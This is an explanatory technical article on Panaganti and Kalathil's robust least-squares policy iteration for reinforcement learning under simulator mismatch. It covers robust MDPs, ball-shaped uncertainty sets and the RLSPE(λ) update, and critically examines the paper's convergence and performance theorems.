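# Robust least-squares policy iteration: Panaganti and Kalathil's 2021 algorithm for reinforcement learning under model mismatch

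## Training a policy on an inaccurate simulator

Robust least-squares policy iteration, or RLSPI, is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Kishan Panaganti and Dileep Kalathil of Texas A&M University designed it for training in a simulator that does not quite match the real world. They first posted the work in June 2020. The October 2020 version is *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2020). The final version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2021 as *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees*. The proceedings list the first author as Kishan Panaganti Badrinath, so later papers often cite the work as Badrinath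 and Kalathil (2021).

Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and real robots are slow, expensive and breakable, so training usually happens in simulation. The simulator's settings rarely match the real robot exactly. Panaganti and Kalathil mention mass, friction, wind, sensor noise and delayed actions as possible differences. The modeller may have approximated, the robot may have changed since, or an adversary may be disturbing it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm, where joint friction, actuator gains (how strongly a motor responds to a command) and link masses determine how torque turns into motion. If the simulated friction is too low, a policy that has learned to stop the arm above a cup will stop the real arm short of it, in a position the policy may never have practised recovering from.

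"Robust" here means robust to wrong dynamics. The reward function is the same in every model the algorithm guards against, so if the reward doesn't match what the designer wants, a robust policy will work reliably toward the wrong goal across many levels of friction.

### A set of models in place of one

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $P_{s,a}(s')$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. Its value function gives the total reward it can expect from each starting state, with later rewards counting for less:

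$$V_{\pi,P}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\alpha^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The discount factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value under a single $P$, that of the simulator, called the nominal model $P^\circ$. The learner can draw next states from $P^\circ$ but cannot see its probabilities, which is what "model-free" means in the title of the 2020 version. A robust MDP replaces the single model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which should contain the real dynamics. Panaganti and Kalathil write every model in this set as $P^\circ+U$, where $U$ comes from a set $\mathcal{U}$ of allowed deviations from the simulator. They need this form because nobody can run a separate simulator for each of infinitely many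 models, but it is feasible to run one simulator and describe how wrong it might be.

The robust value function scores a policy by the worst model in the set, and the aim is the policy with the best such score:

$$V_\pi=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}V_{\pi,P},\qquad V^*=\max_\pi\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}V_{\pi,P}.$$

One can read this as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an opponent, traditionally called "nature", responds with the transition probabilities that give that policy the lowest expected return.

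How much freedom nature has decides whether anyone can solve the game. The standard assumption is rectangularity: nature chooses the worst case separately for each state and action, and its choice in one place does not restrict its choice anywhere else. A minimisation over whole models then breaks up into many small ones, each about a single step. Iyengar (2005) proved in *Robust Dynamic Programming* that under this assumption the main results of dynamic programming, the standard way of solving MDPs, carry over to the robust case. Without some form of rectangularity, Li and colleagues note, even evaluating a fixed policy becomes NP-hard, also when the number of states is finite and the uncertainty set is a polyhedron. (They use a slightly weaker form, in which nature chooses once per state and may tie the actions in that state together.)

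The rectangularity assumption can make the robust policy too cautious. A real robot joint has one friction coefficient, whatever the arm is doing. But a rectangular set that allows for high and low friction also contains models in which friction is high in the states where high friction lowers the return and low in the states where low friction does. No physical arm behaves like that, so the worst case used to choose the policy can be worse than anything that could happen. Allowing the transition probabilities to vary over time does not add to this problem in discounted problems without an end date. For these, Nilim and El Ghaoui proved in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the optimal worst-case value is the same whether the probabilities are fixed once or can change at every step.

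### One robust update by hand

Dynamic programming finds a value function by repeated updating. It starts from any guess $V$ and replaces each state's value with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of where the policy leads next. The robust Bellman operator $T_\pi$ does the same under the worst allowed model. With the set written as deviations from $P^\circ$, it splits into three parts:

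$$T_\pi(V)(s)=r(s,\pi(s))+\alpha\sum_{s'}P^\circ_{s,\pi(s)}(s')V(s')+\alpha\,\sigma_{\mathcal{U}_{s,\pi(s)}}(V).$$

The first term is the reward and the second is the expectation under the nominal model, as in an ordinary MDP. The third contains $\sigma_{\mathcal{U}}(V)=\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}u^\top V$, the lowest change in expected next-state value that any allowed deviation from the nominal model can cause. This minimum is never positive if $\mathcal{U}$ includes zero deviation.

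For example, the policy's action in some state might earn a reward of 1 and lead to one of two next states, worth 10 and 0. The simulator gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the discount factor $\alpha$ is 0.9. The nominal expectation is $0.8\times10+0.2\times0=8$, so the ordinary update gives $1+0.9\times8=8.2$.

Now suppose the deviation can be any vector of Euclidean length at most 0.1 whose entries sum to zero, so that the probabilities still sum to one. With two next states, the only harmful direction is $(-t,\,t)$, which has length $t\sqrt2$, so $t$ can be at most $0.1/\sqrt2\approx0.0707$. In the worst case, that much probability moves from the good state to the bad one, leaving them with probabilities of roughly 0.729 and 0.271. The worst-case term is $-0.0707\times10\approx-0.707$, and the robust update gives $1+0.9\times(8-0.707)\approx7.56$.

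The size of the penalty depends on how far apart the next-state values are. If both next states were worth 8, the ordinary update would again give 8.2, and so would the robust update, because shifting probability between them would change nothing. A robust learner would choose this action over one with the same ordinary update but unequal next-state values, while an ordinary learner would have no preference. The robust method therefore avoids situations in which an error in the simulator would greatly reduce the return.

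A single update accounts for only one step ahead, but repeated updates converge from any starting estimate to the robust value function $V_\pi$. This is because $T_\pi$ is a contraction in the maximum norm, so each update shrinks the largest difference between any two value estimates to at most $\alpha$ times its size, and $V_\pi$ is its only fixed point. If each update also uses the best action in every state, the fixed point is $V^*$.

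### Why a table of values is not enough

All of this assumes that we can store and update a number for every state. CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart balances a pole, has four continuous state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. Dividing each into 100 intervals gives 100 million states. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would have $10^{28}$. This "curse of dimensionality" limits learning as well as memory, because a table entry improves only when the learner visits that state, and the learner will visit almost none of them.

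Linear function approximation replaces the table with a weighted sum of features,

$$\bar V(s)=\phi(s)^\top w=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\phi_i(s)\,w_i,\qquad\text{or}\quad\bar V=\Phi w \text{ for all states at once.}$$

The designer fixes the $L$ features in advance. They might be smooth bumps centred on chosen points of the state space. The algorithm learns only the $L$ weights in $w$, where $L$ is far smaller than the number of states. A visit to one state changes the weights, which also changes the estimates for all states with similar features, including ones the learner has never visited.

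The true robust value function is usually not a weighted sum of the chosen features, so some approximation error remains however long the training lasts. The Bellman update also tends to produce a function that is not such a sum, so the algorithm has to project the result onto the set of weighted sums after every update. In ordinary MDPs, this projection is fairly harmless when the training data come from the policy being evaluated. Li and colleagues point out that in robust MDPs, combining the projection with a worst-case update can make the estimates diverge unless the uncertainty set and the discount factor satisfy a restrictive condition.

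### What earlier work had and lacked

The idea of letting transition probabilities range over a set goes back at least to a 1973 article by Satia and Lave. The modern theory dates from the work of Iyengar and from Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Iyengar provided robust counterparts of the classical solution methods, value iteration and policy iteration. Nilim and El Ghaoui worked on making the sets statistically sensible and easy to compute with. In the short version of their work, they warn that putting a separate interval around each probability describes statistical uncertainty badly and leads to very conservative policies. They instead build sets from observed transition counts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A simple bisection search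 finds the worst case in these sets, and they report that robustness adds practically no computation. However, these are all planning methods, which require the full uncertainty set as input and store values in a table.

Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, replaced the table with linear features, which they use to repeatedly evaluate and improve a policy. They show that if the evaluation error stays below $\delta$ in every state and action, the policies end up within $2\alpha\delta/(1-\alpha)^2$ of the optimum. At $\alpha=0.9$ that is $180\delta$, so the bound is mainly of theoretical value. They tested the method on trading options, with a model estimated from price histories. Over 100 experiments, the robust policy was less likely than the ordinary one to end with either a low or a high payoff. When the true price process had a different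 form from the estimated one, the robust policy did consistently better. The method learns its weights from sampled trajectories, but it still needs a known model to compute the worst-case term at each sampled state.

*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Roy, Xu and Pokutta, 2017) extended robust methods to an unknown model. Its uncertainty set is a confidence region, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, centred on the simulator's unknown probabilities. Panaganti and Kalathil adopted this description. Roy and colleagues used it to build robust versions of model-free algorithms, including Q-learning, which learns a value for each state and action directly from experience. For the tabular version, they proved that the learned values come close to those of the optimal robust policy. Because the algorithm does not know where the simulator's probabilities lie, it has to use an approximate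 region, and the error depends on the gap between that region and the true one. If the gap is zero, the values are exactly right. If it is 0.05 by their measure and $\alpha=0.9$, the upper bound on the relative error is already about 82%.

Panaganti and Kalathil write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first least-squares policy iteration for robust reinforcement learning with guarantees on the policy it produces. (The non-robust original, LSPI, dates from 2003.) The paper by Roy and colleagues does not contradict this claim, although its abstract reports a proof that robust approximate policy iteration converges for linear features. Their theorem on linear features shows only that the robust update contracts for a fixed policy, and the corollary bounds how far the resulting estimate lies from that policy's robust value. The proof never replaces the policy with a better one,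 and the paper does not bound how far the last policy in such a sequence falls short of the best. Their gradient methods, which also cover nonlinear features, converge to a local minimum of an error measure, again without a bound on the policy.

This achievement is narrower than it may sound, because the results of the two earlier papers can almost be combined. The bound by Tamar and colleagues holds however the policies are evaluated, so one could in principle use the evaluation error from Roy and colleagues in it. But the bound requires a limit on the error in the worst state, whereas a least-squares fit controls a weighted average of squared errors over all states. Converting the average into a maximum can multiply the error bound by $1/\sqrt{d_{\min}}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the share of time that the training run spends in the state it visits least. With a million equally visited states,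 the factor is 1,000. Rémi Munos had derived bounds directly in the averaged form for ordinary policy iteration in 2003, and Tamar and colleagues wrote that extending them to the robust case "requires further work". Panaganti and Kalathil extended them to that case for an algorithm that needs only samples from the simulator.

In the conclusion of the ICML version, Panaganti and Kalathil go further and call their method the first model-free algorithm with function approximation for learning the optimal robust policy. That claim is harder to defend, because they cite a 2019 kernel-based method by Lim and Autef that finds the robust value function from a batch of data.

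## How the algorithm evaluates and improves a policy

RLSPI extends least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which Lagoudakis and Parr introduced in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (2003). LSPI uses Q-values, where $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. It approximates these values with a weighted sum of features, $\phi(s,a)^\top w$, and alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it.

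The evaluation step finds weights for the current policy from samples, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. If the estimate were exact, $\phi(s,a)^\top w$ would on average equal $r+\alpha\,\phi(s',\pi(s'))^\top w$. There are usually far more samples than weights, so LSPI combines them into one linear system with as many equations as weights, and solves it:

$$\sum_i \phi(s_i,a_i)\big(\phi(s_i,a_i)-\alpha\,\phi(s'_i,\pi(s'_i))\big)^\top w=\sum_i\phi(s_i,a_i)\,r_i.$$

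The improvement step then switches to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value in each state. The policy enters the equations only through $\pi(s'_i)$, so LSPI can reuse the same samples for every new policy. In one run on a chain of four states, using 50 samples of random moves, LSPI reached the best policy in the second round and stopped in the fourth, when the weights had converged.

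RLSPI keeps this alternation but bases its evaluation step on least-squares policy evaluation, LSPE(λ), which updates the weights gradually instead of solving for them at once. *Improved Temporal Difference Methods with Linear Function Approximation* (Bertsekas, Borkar and Nedić, 2003) gives the update as $w+\gamma B^{-1}(Aw+b)$, where $\gamma$ is a step size and $A$, $B$ and $b$ are averages over the samples. A robust method needs a gradual update like this because the worst-case term makes the equation for $w$ nonlinear, so a single matrix inversion no longer solves it.

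The λ in LSPE(λ) controls how much weight longer updates get. An update with $m+1$ steps uses $m+1$ sampled rewards and then the current value estimate. LSPE(λ) averages updates of all lengths, giving this one weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^m$. At $\lambda=0$ it uses only the one-step update, while at $\lambda=0.5$ the first three updates get weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Longer updates depend less on the imperfect features. For ordinary MDPs, the error is at most $(1-\alpha\lambda)/(1-\alpha)$ times the smallest error the features allow. With $\alpha=0.9$, that factor is 10 at $\lambda=0$ and 1.9 at $\lambda=0.9$.

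### The worst case inside the worst case

The obvious robust version applies the same mix to the robust Bellman operator:

$$T^{(\lambda)}_\pi(V)=(1-\lambda)\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}\lambda^m\,T_\pi^{m+1}(V).$$

In the ICML version of the paper, Badrinath and Kalathil show why a learner with only a simulator cannot use it. The trouble starts with two steps. Leaving out the subscripts for the policy,

$$TV=r+\alpha P^\circ V+\alpha\,\sigma(V),$$
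$$T^2V=r+\alpha P^\circ r+(\alpha P^\circ)^2V+\alpha^2P^\circ\sigma(V)+\alpha\,\sigma(TV).$$

A learner can estimate every term except the last by following the policy for two steps. It adds up the rewards, evaluates $V$ at the state it reaches, and computes $\sigma(V)$ from its current weights. The last term, $\sigma(TV)$, is the worst case for the values after an update. Those values contain expectations under $P^\circ$, which the learner does not know. Replacing the expectations with single samples would bias the result, because the minimum over noisy values is on average lower than the minimum over their means. With three steps, the last term contains three nested minimums.

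Badrinath and Kalathil replace $\sigma(TV)$ with $\sigma(V)$, and do the same at every later step. Their approximate robust TD(λ) operator is

$$\widetilde T^{(\lambda)}_\pi(V)=(1-\lambda)\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}\lambda^m\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{m}(\alpha P^\circ_\pi)^t\big(r_\pi+\alpha\,\sigma_{\widehat{\mathcal U}_\pi}(V)\big)+(\alpha P^\circ_\pi)^{m+1}V\Big],$$

where $\widehat{\mathcal U}$ is a stand-in for the true set $\mathcal U$. The worst-case term now acts like a negative reward at each step, computed once from the current estimate.

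Suppose a policy moves between a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, and stays where it is with probability 0.8. As in the earlier one-step example, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and deviations have length at most 0.1, so at most about 0.0707 of probability can shift to the bad state. Starting from a guess of zero for both states, the exact two-step update gives 1.656 and 0.116. The approximate update gives 1.72 and 0.18, about 0.064 too high in both states, because the starting values are equal and so carry no penalty. At the true robust values, about 4.70 and 2.53, both updates leave the values unchanged.

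This holds in general when $\widehat{\mathcal U}=\mathcal U$. The robust value function satisfies $TV_\pi=V_\pi$, so $\sigma(TV_\pi)$ equals $\sigma(V_\pi)$, however many steps the update has. In the proof, Badrinath and Kalathil substitute $V_\pi-\alpha P^\circ_\pi V_\pi$ for $r_\pi+\alpha\sigma(V_\pi)$. Neighbouring terms in the sum then cancel, leaving only $V_\pi$.

One can also rearrange the operator, still with $\widehat{\mathcal U}=\mathcal U$, into

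$$\widetilde T^{(\lambda)}_\pi(V)-V=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(\alpha\lambda P^\circ_\pi)^t\,\big(T_\pi V-V\big).$$

This sum defines an invertible matrix, so the left side is zero only if $T_\pi V=V$, and $V_\pi$ is the only fixed point. This doesn't guarantee that repeated updates converge to $V_\pi$, especially when each update also projects onto the features. At $\lambda=0$, only the one-step update remains. It contains no nested minimum, so the exact and approximate operators are identical. All the paper's experiments use $\lambda=0$.

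Roy and colleagues had already used this substitution in their table-based robust TD(λ) method, which adds the worst-case term of the current estimate at every step of a trajectory. Panaganti and Kalathil turned the substitution into an explicit operator and used it to build a least-squares method with features.

### A ball that may contain impossible models

The other obstacle is that the learner does not know the true set. A natural choice for $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ is a ball of radius $R$:

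$$\mathcal U_{s,a}=\Big\{u:\ \|u\|_2\le R,\ \ \sum_{s'}u(s')=0,\ \ -P^\circ_{s,a}(s')\le u(s')\le 1-P^\circ_{s,a}(s')\Big\}.$$

The last condition keeps every probability in $P^\circ+u$ between 0 and 1, but checking it requires $P^\circ$, so Badrinath and Kalathil follow Roy and colleagues and drop the condition. The resulting $\widehat{\mathcal U}_{s,a}$ is easy to write down, but some of its members do not give valid probabilities.

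Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.05 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.95. A ball of radius 0.1 allows 0.0707 of probability to move from the first state to the second, which leaves the first with a probability of −0.0207. The worst-case term is then −0.707, although no valid model can lower the expected value by more than 0.5. The ball always contains the true uncertainty set, so the error always makes the estimate too cautious.

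Roy and colleagues point out that the two sets coincide if the simulator's probabilities are all far enough from 0 and 1. This is almost never true in a large state space, because most states are unreachable in one step from a given state, and a single next state with probability zero makes the sets differ.

The constant $\rho$ measures the mismatch between the two sets. It is the largest distance, over all states and actions, between any member of one set and any vector that belongs only to the other, divided by $d_{\min}$. The distance weights each state by $d$, the long-run share of time the training run spends there, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest such share. If the sets are equal, $\rho$ is 0 by convention. The error in the worst-case term is at most $\rho\|V\|_d$.

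This measure is crude because it uses the farthest pair of vectors. In the example, if both states are visited equally often, $\rho$ is about 0.28. Roy and colleagues instead measure how far a member of $\widehat{\mathcal U}$ can be from the *nearest* member of $\mathcal U$, which here gives about 0.04. The actual error in the worst-case term is 0.207, while the bound based on $\rho$ allows 2. $\rho$ also doesn't shrink smoothly as the sets become more alike. Even a small region of invalid vectors at the edge of the ball can keep $\rho$ close to the ball's full width, and $\rho$ drops to zero only when that region is gone. It also grows with the number of states. For a deterministic simulator with a million equally visited states, a ball of radius 0.1 gives $\rho=200$, but the convergence theorem requires $\rho$ to be at least below $1/\alpha$.

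### One step of RLSPE(λ)

RLSPE(λ) estimates the robust value of a fixed policy from a single long run in the simulator. For simplicity, this description uses features of the state alone. At each time $t$ the learner is in state $s_t$, takes the action $\pi(s_t)$, and observes the reward and the next state $s_{t+1}$.

It then updates the eligibility trace, a fading record of the features it has recently met:

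$$z_t=\alpha\lambda\,z_{t-1}+\phi(s_t).$$

With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the features of a state visited three steps ago have about 9% of their original weight in the trace. The trace lets later rewards and penalties affect the values of earlier states. At $\lambda=0$, it contains only the current features.

Next come four averages over all the steps so far:

| Quantity | Average of | What it captures | In LSPE(λ)? |
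|---|---|---|---|
| $A_t$ | $z_\tau\big(\alpha\phi(s_{\tau+1})-\phi(s_\tau)\big)^\top$ | How the discounted next value minus the current value depends on the weights | Yes |
| $B_t$ | $\phi(s_\tau)\phi(s_\tau)^\top$ | How often features occur, alone and together | Yes |
| $b_t$ | $z_\tau\,r(s_\tau,\pi(s_\tau))$ | Rewards, credited to recent features | Yes |
| $C_t(w)$ | $\alpha\,z_\tau\,\sigma_{\widehat{\mathcal U}_{s_\tau,\pi(s_\tau)}}(\Phi w)$ | Worst-case penalties, credited to recent features | No |

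Finally, the learner moves the weights:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\gamma_tB_t^{-1}\big(A_tw_t+b_t+C_t(w_t)\big).$$

The bracket measures how far the current estimate is, on average over the run, from satisfying the robust Bellman equation. For each step of the run, it takes the reward, the discounted next value and the discounted penalty, subtracts the current value, and multiplies the result by the trace. $B_t^{-1}$ converts this into a change of weights, as in linear regression. If every state has its own feature, $\lambda$ is 0 and the averages are accurate, setting $\gamma_t=1$ gives the one-step robust update. In the two-state example, the weights go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1.656, 0.116).

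$C_t(w)$ is the only addition to LSPE(λ), but it is harder to maintain than the other averages. The learner can update $A_t$, $B_t$ and $b_t$ by adding one new term, whereas the penalties in $C_t(w)$ depend on the weights, so the penalties for all earlier steps change whenever the weights do. If every state and action has the same ball, the penalty is the same number at every step, and the learner can multiply it by the average trace. That number depends on the values of all states, but it has a closed formula for a ball.

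The step sizes must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with $\gamma_t=1/(t+1)$. Bertsekas and colleagues proved that ordinary LSPE(λ) converges even with a constant step size of 1, but their proof relies on the update being linear in the weights, so it does not apply directly to the robust version.

### From evaluation to a better policy

The complete RLSPI algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy $\pi_0$ and uses features $\phi(s,a)$ of the state and action together. In round $k$ it does the following:

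1. Reset the weights and the time counter.
2. Run $\pi_k$ in the simulator, updating the weights by RLSPE(λ) at each step, until they change by less than a tolerance $\epsilon_0$.
3. Set $\pi_{k+1}(s)=\arg\max_a\phi(s,a)^\top w$ and begin the next round.

The algorithm can easily stop too early, because its shrinking step sizes make the weight changes small even when the weights are far from their limit. LSPI has no step size, and its stopping rule compares the weights of successive policies.

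Like LSPI, RLSPI learns Q-values so that it can choose actions without knowing $P^\circ$. To choose an action from state values, it would have to compute the reward, the expected next value and the worst-case term for each action, and the expectation requires $P^\circ$. With Q-values, it only has to compare one number per action.

Q-values also create a coverage problem. Badrinath and Kalathil define policies as deterministic, and the algorithm collects its data with the policy it is evaluating. It therefore sees only one action in each state, and it estimates the values of the others by extrapolating from states where the policy does take them. Lagoudakis and Parr warned that in a multi-step version of their own method, LSPI, Q-values learned from the policy's own episodes are inaccurate for the actions it does not take. LSPI can avoid the problem by learning from random actions. Badrinath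 and Kalathil say that their evaluation results also apply to Q-values, but these results assume that the run keeps returning to every state. For Q-values, the run would have to keep returning to every pair of state and action, which it cannot do under a deterministic policy if there is a choice of actions. Badrinath and Kalathil mention that known techniques would allow data from a different policy, and present the simpler version for clarity.

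The proof about the whole loop uses state values, "for notational convenience and consistency", and its greedy step differs from the algorithm's. In the proof, the next policy maximises $\widetilde T^{(\lambda)}_\pi(\bar V_k)$, where $\bar V_k$ is the estimated value of the current policy. For $\lambda>0$, finding that policy is itself a planning problem, since the policy affects every step of the update. The algorithm only picks the action with the highest fitted Q-value.

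At $\lambda=0$, rewriting part of the proof in Q-values seems to repair the difference, although Badrinath and Kalathil do not do this. That part requires the new policy to score at least as well as any other after one robust update of the current estimate. Choosing the action with the highest Q-value in every next state ensures this if all models in the set are valid, because higher next-state values then give a higher expectation under each model. The argument fails for $\lambda>0$, because the action with the highest current estimate need not be best over several steps.

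If $\widehat{\mathcal U}$ uses the same ball for every state and action, as in the paper's example, every state and action gets the same penalty. In a problem that never ends, this lowers all values by the same amount. In the two-state example, the robust values are both 1.38 lower than the ordinary values of 6.09 and 3.91. Subtracting a constant from all Q-values does not change which action is best, so if the features can represent a constant and the evaluation converges, RLSPI chooses the same policy as it would with no uncertainty set.

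The preference described earlier, for actions whose next states have similar values, depends on penalties that differ between actions. The true set produces such differences because nature can only take probability away from next states that have some. $\widehat{\mathcal U}$ omits this condition, so in tasks that don't end, the policy can change only if the designer varies the ball between states or actions, or if the features cannot represent a constant. In tasks that end, the policy can also change if the penalty stops when the episode does, because the penalty then works like a fixed deduction from the reward at each step and favours shorter episodes.

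## What the theorems guarantee and under which conditions

Badrinath and Kalathil prove four theorems. Theorems 1 and 2 concern RLSPE(λ), the evaluation of a fixed policy. Theorems 3 and 4 limit how far RLSPI's policies can fall short of the best robust policy. All four measure errors as an average over states,

$$\|V\|_d=\sqrt{\sum_s d(s)\,V(s)^2},$$

with the same weights $d(s)$ as in the definition of $\rho$. An error in a rarely visited state therefore counts for little.

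### When the evaluation converges

The robust Bellman operator is a contraction in the maximum norm. RLSPE(λ) combines it with $\Pi$, the projection onto the nearest weighted sum of features in the norm above. $\Pi$ never increases distances in the weighted norm, but it can increase them in the maximum norm, so the two steps together need not be a contraction in either. Assumption 2, which Badrinath and Kalathil take from Tamar and colleagues, solves this by limiting the uncertainty set. There must be a constant $\beta<1$ and an exploration policy $\pi_e$, the policy that collects the data, such that

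$$\alpha P_{s,\pi(s)}(s')\le\beta P^\circ_{s,\pi_e(s)}(s')$$

for every allowed model $P$ and all states $s$ and $s'$. The exploration policy must also keep returning to every state. Any transition that is likely under some allowed model must then be reasonably likely in the training data too.

Under this assumption, Theorem 1 states that a projected update with the approximate operator multiplies the distance between two value estimates by at most

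$$c=\frac{\beta(2-\lambda)+\rho\alpha}{1-\beta\lambda}.$$

If $c$ is below 1, the update is a contraction with a single fixed point $\Phi w_\pi$. Its distance from the true robust value function is at most

$$\frac{e_\Phi+e_{\mathcal U}}{1-c}.$$

Here $e_\Phi=\|V_\pi-\Pi V_\pi\|_d$ is the smallest error achievable with the features. The second error, $e_{\mathcal U}=\beta\rho\|V_\pi\|_d/(1-\beta\lambda)$, comes from using $\widehat{\mathcal U}$ in place of $\mathcal U$. At $c=0.66$ the bound is about three times the sum of the two errors.

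The proof bounds the nominal expectation and the worst-case term separately. Assumption 2 implies that a step under the nominal model shrinks differences by at least the factor $\beta$, while the worst-case term contributes at most $\beta+\rho\alpha$. Summing these bounds over updates of all lengths gives $c$. One line of the published proof treats the deviations in $\mathcal U$ as if they were never negative. The result still holds if the simulator is in the uncertainty set, because a valid model cannot lower a transition's probability by more than its probability under the simulator.

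Theorem 2 shows that if $c<1$, the weights of RLSPE(λ), the algorithm that learns from samples, converge to $w_\pi$ with probability 1. The proof tracks the squared distance between the current value estimate and the limit. The exact update reduces this distance because it is a contraction, and the errors in the sampled averages shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt t$. Convergence then follows from a general result that Nedić and Bertsekas published in 2003. The new part of the proof shows that the errors in the nonlinear penalty term $C_t(w)$ also shrink at this rate. Theorem 2 gives no convergence rate for the weights, so a user cannot use it to decide how long to run the simulator.

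### From evaluation errors to a worse policy

Theorem 3 adds Assumption 3, which requires each policy to be its own exploration policy and to keep returning to every state in the simulator. The assumption also introduces three constants. $\delta$ is an upper limit on the feature error $\|V_{\pi_k}-\Pi V_{\pi_k}\|$ for every policy $\pi_k$ the algorithm produces. $C_1$ and $C_2$ measure how well the training runs cover the states that matter for the final loss. One chooses a distribution $\mu$ over states in which to measure this loss, such as the states in which a robot starts work. The proof uses the evaluation error in the states reached from there under a mixture of the optimal policy and the algorithm's own. The product $C_1C_2$ limits how many times more often those states occur in this mixture than in training. It is always at least 1, and if a state makes up 10% of the mixture but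 only 0.1% of a training run, it must be at least 100.

With these constants and $\rho=0$, Theorem 3 bounds the loss of the policies in the long run:

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\|V^*-V_{\pi_k}\|_\mu\le\frac{2\sqrt{C_1C_2}\;c}{(1-c)^3}\,\delta.$$

The bound uses a limit superior because approximate policy iteration may not converge to a single policy. It can cycle among several, and the bound covers the worst of those that keep recurring.

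The proof adapts the one Munos gave for ordinary policy iteration. It shows that the loss after each round is at most $c$ times an average of the loss before it, plus terms for the evaluation error and for any harm the last policy change did. Applying this bound repeatedly gives a factor of $2c/(1-c)^2$ on the evaluation error. Theorem 1 limits that error to $\delta/(1-c)$, which is why the final bound has $(1-c)^3$ in the denominator.

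One step in the published proof is wrong. It bounds the change in value from one policy to the next, in either direction, by a multiple of the evaluation error. With perfect evaluation this bound would be zero, so no policy could improve on the one before. The theorem only needs a bound on how much *worse* the next policy can be. At $\lambda=0$ that bound can be proved and the argument completed, because the robust Bellman operator is monotone, meaning that raising the value estimates never lowers the result. For $\lambda>0$ the approximate operator may not be monotone, and it is not obvious how to repair the proof.

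Theorem 4 relies on the same step and gives a bound that holds after any number $K$ of rounds. The bound is the sum of a term proportional to $c^{(K+1)/2}$, which goes to zero as $K$ grows, and a multiple of the largest evaluation error so far.

Both theorems assume that every evaluation runs to convergence. Badrinath and Kalathil prove them only for $\rho=0$, where the algorithm's uncertainty set is exactly the true one. They call the general proof "straightforward" and omit it because the algebra is lengthy. The guarantee on the policy therefore does not cover the usual case, in which the ball contains impossible models.

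### The discount factor must be below one half

The condition $c<1$ is stricter than it looks. Multiplying it out gives $\beta(2-\lambda)+\rho\alpha<1-\beta\lambda$. The terms with $\lambda$ cancel, which leaves

$$2\beta+\rho\alpha<1.$$

No choice of $\lambda$ can make this hold if it fails. (If it does hold, a larger $\lambda$ improves the bounds. With $\beta=0.33$ and $\rho=0$, $c$ falls from 0.66 at $\lambda=0$ towards 0.49 as $\lambda$ approaches 1.)

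Since probabilities sum to one, summing Assumption 2 over all next states gives $\alpha\le\beta$. So the discount factor $\alpha$ must be below 1/2, even with a perfectly known uncertainty set. A reward ten steps away then counts for less than 0.1% as much as an immediate one. If a robot arm needs hundreds of small steps to reach a cup, the reward for reaching it would be discounted to almost nothing at the first step.

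Part of this restriction comes from the method of proof. At $\lambda=0$ and $\rho=0$, the approximate operator is the robust Bellman operator, and the paper's Proposition 2 shows that its projected version contracts by the factor $\beta$. Theorem 1 gives $2\beta$ for the same operator because it bounds the nominal expectation and the worst-case term separately and adds the two bounds. When there is no uncertainty, $\beta$ can equal $\alpha$ and RLSPE(λ) becomes ordinary LSPE(λ), which converges for every discount factor below 1, but Theorem 1 would still require $\alpha<1/2$.

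### How much mismatch the guarantee covers

Using the factor $\beta$ removes the limit of one half, but not the limit on the uncertainty set. Assumption 2 alone is fairly flexible, because the exploration policy may take actions that the evaluated policy does not, and so reach states that the evaluated policy would reach only under another model. Assumption 3 removes this freedom. When each policy has to explore for itself, the condition becomes

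$$P_{s,\pi(s)}(s')\le\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,P^\circ_{s,\pi(s)}(s').$$

An allowed model can give a transition at most $\beta/\alpha$ times its probability in the simulator, so it cannot add a transition that has zero probability in the simulator.

The table shows what this means for $\alpha=0.3$, $\lambda=0$ and $\rho=0$. The multiplier is the coefficient of $\sqrt{C_1C_2}\,\delta$ in Theorem 3. The last column uses the smaller factor $\beta$ instead of $c$.

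| Largest allowed excess over the nominal probability | β | Multiplier in Theorem 3 | Multiplier with factor β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 19 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 34 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1,800 | 5.4 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy's value at this discount factor lies between 0 and 1.43. With an excess of 10%, the bound in Theorem 3 is below the largest possible loss only if the features fit every policy's values to within 3% of that range. With an excess of 50%, the fit must be within 0.06%. Even the smaller factor helps little at realistic discount factors. At $\alpha=0.9$ it allows an excess of at most 11%, and an excess of 5% already makes the multiplier about 11,000.

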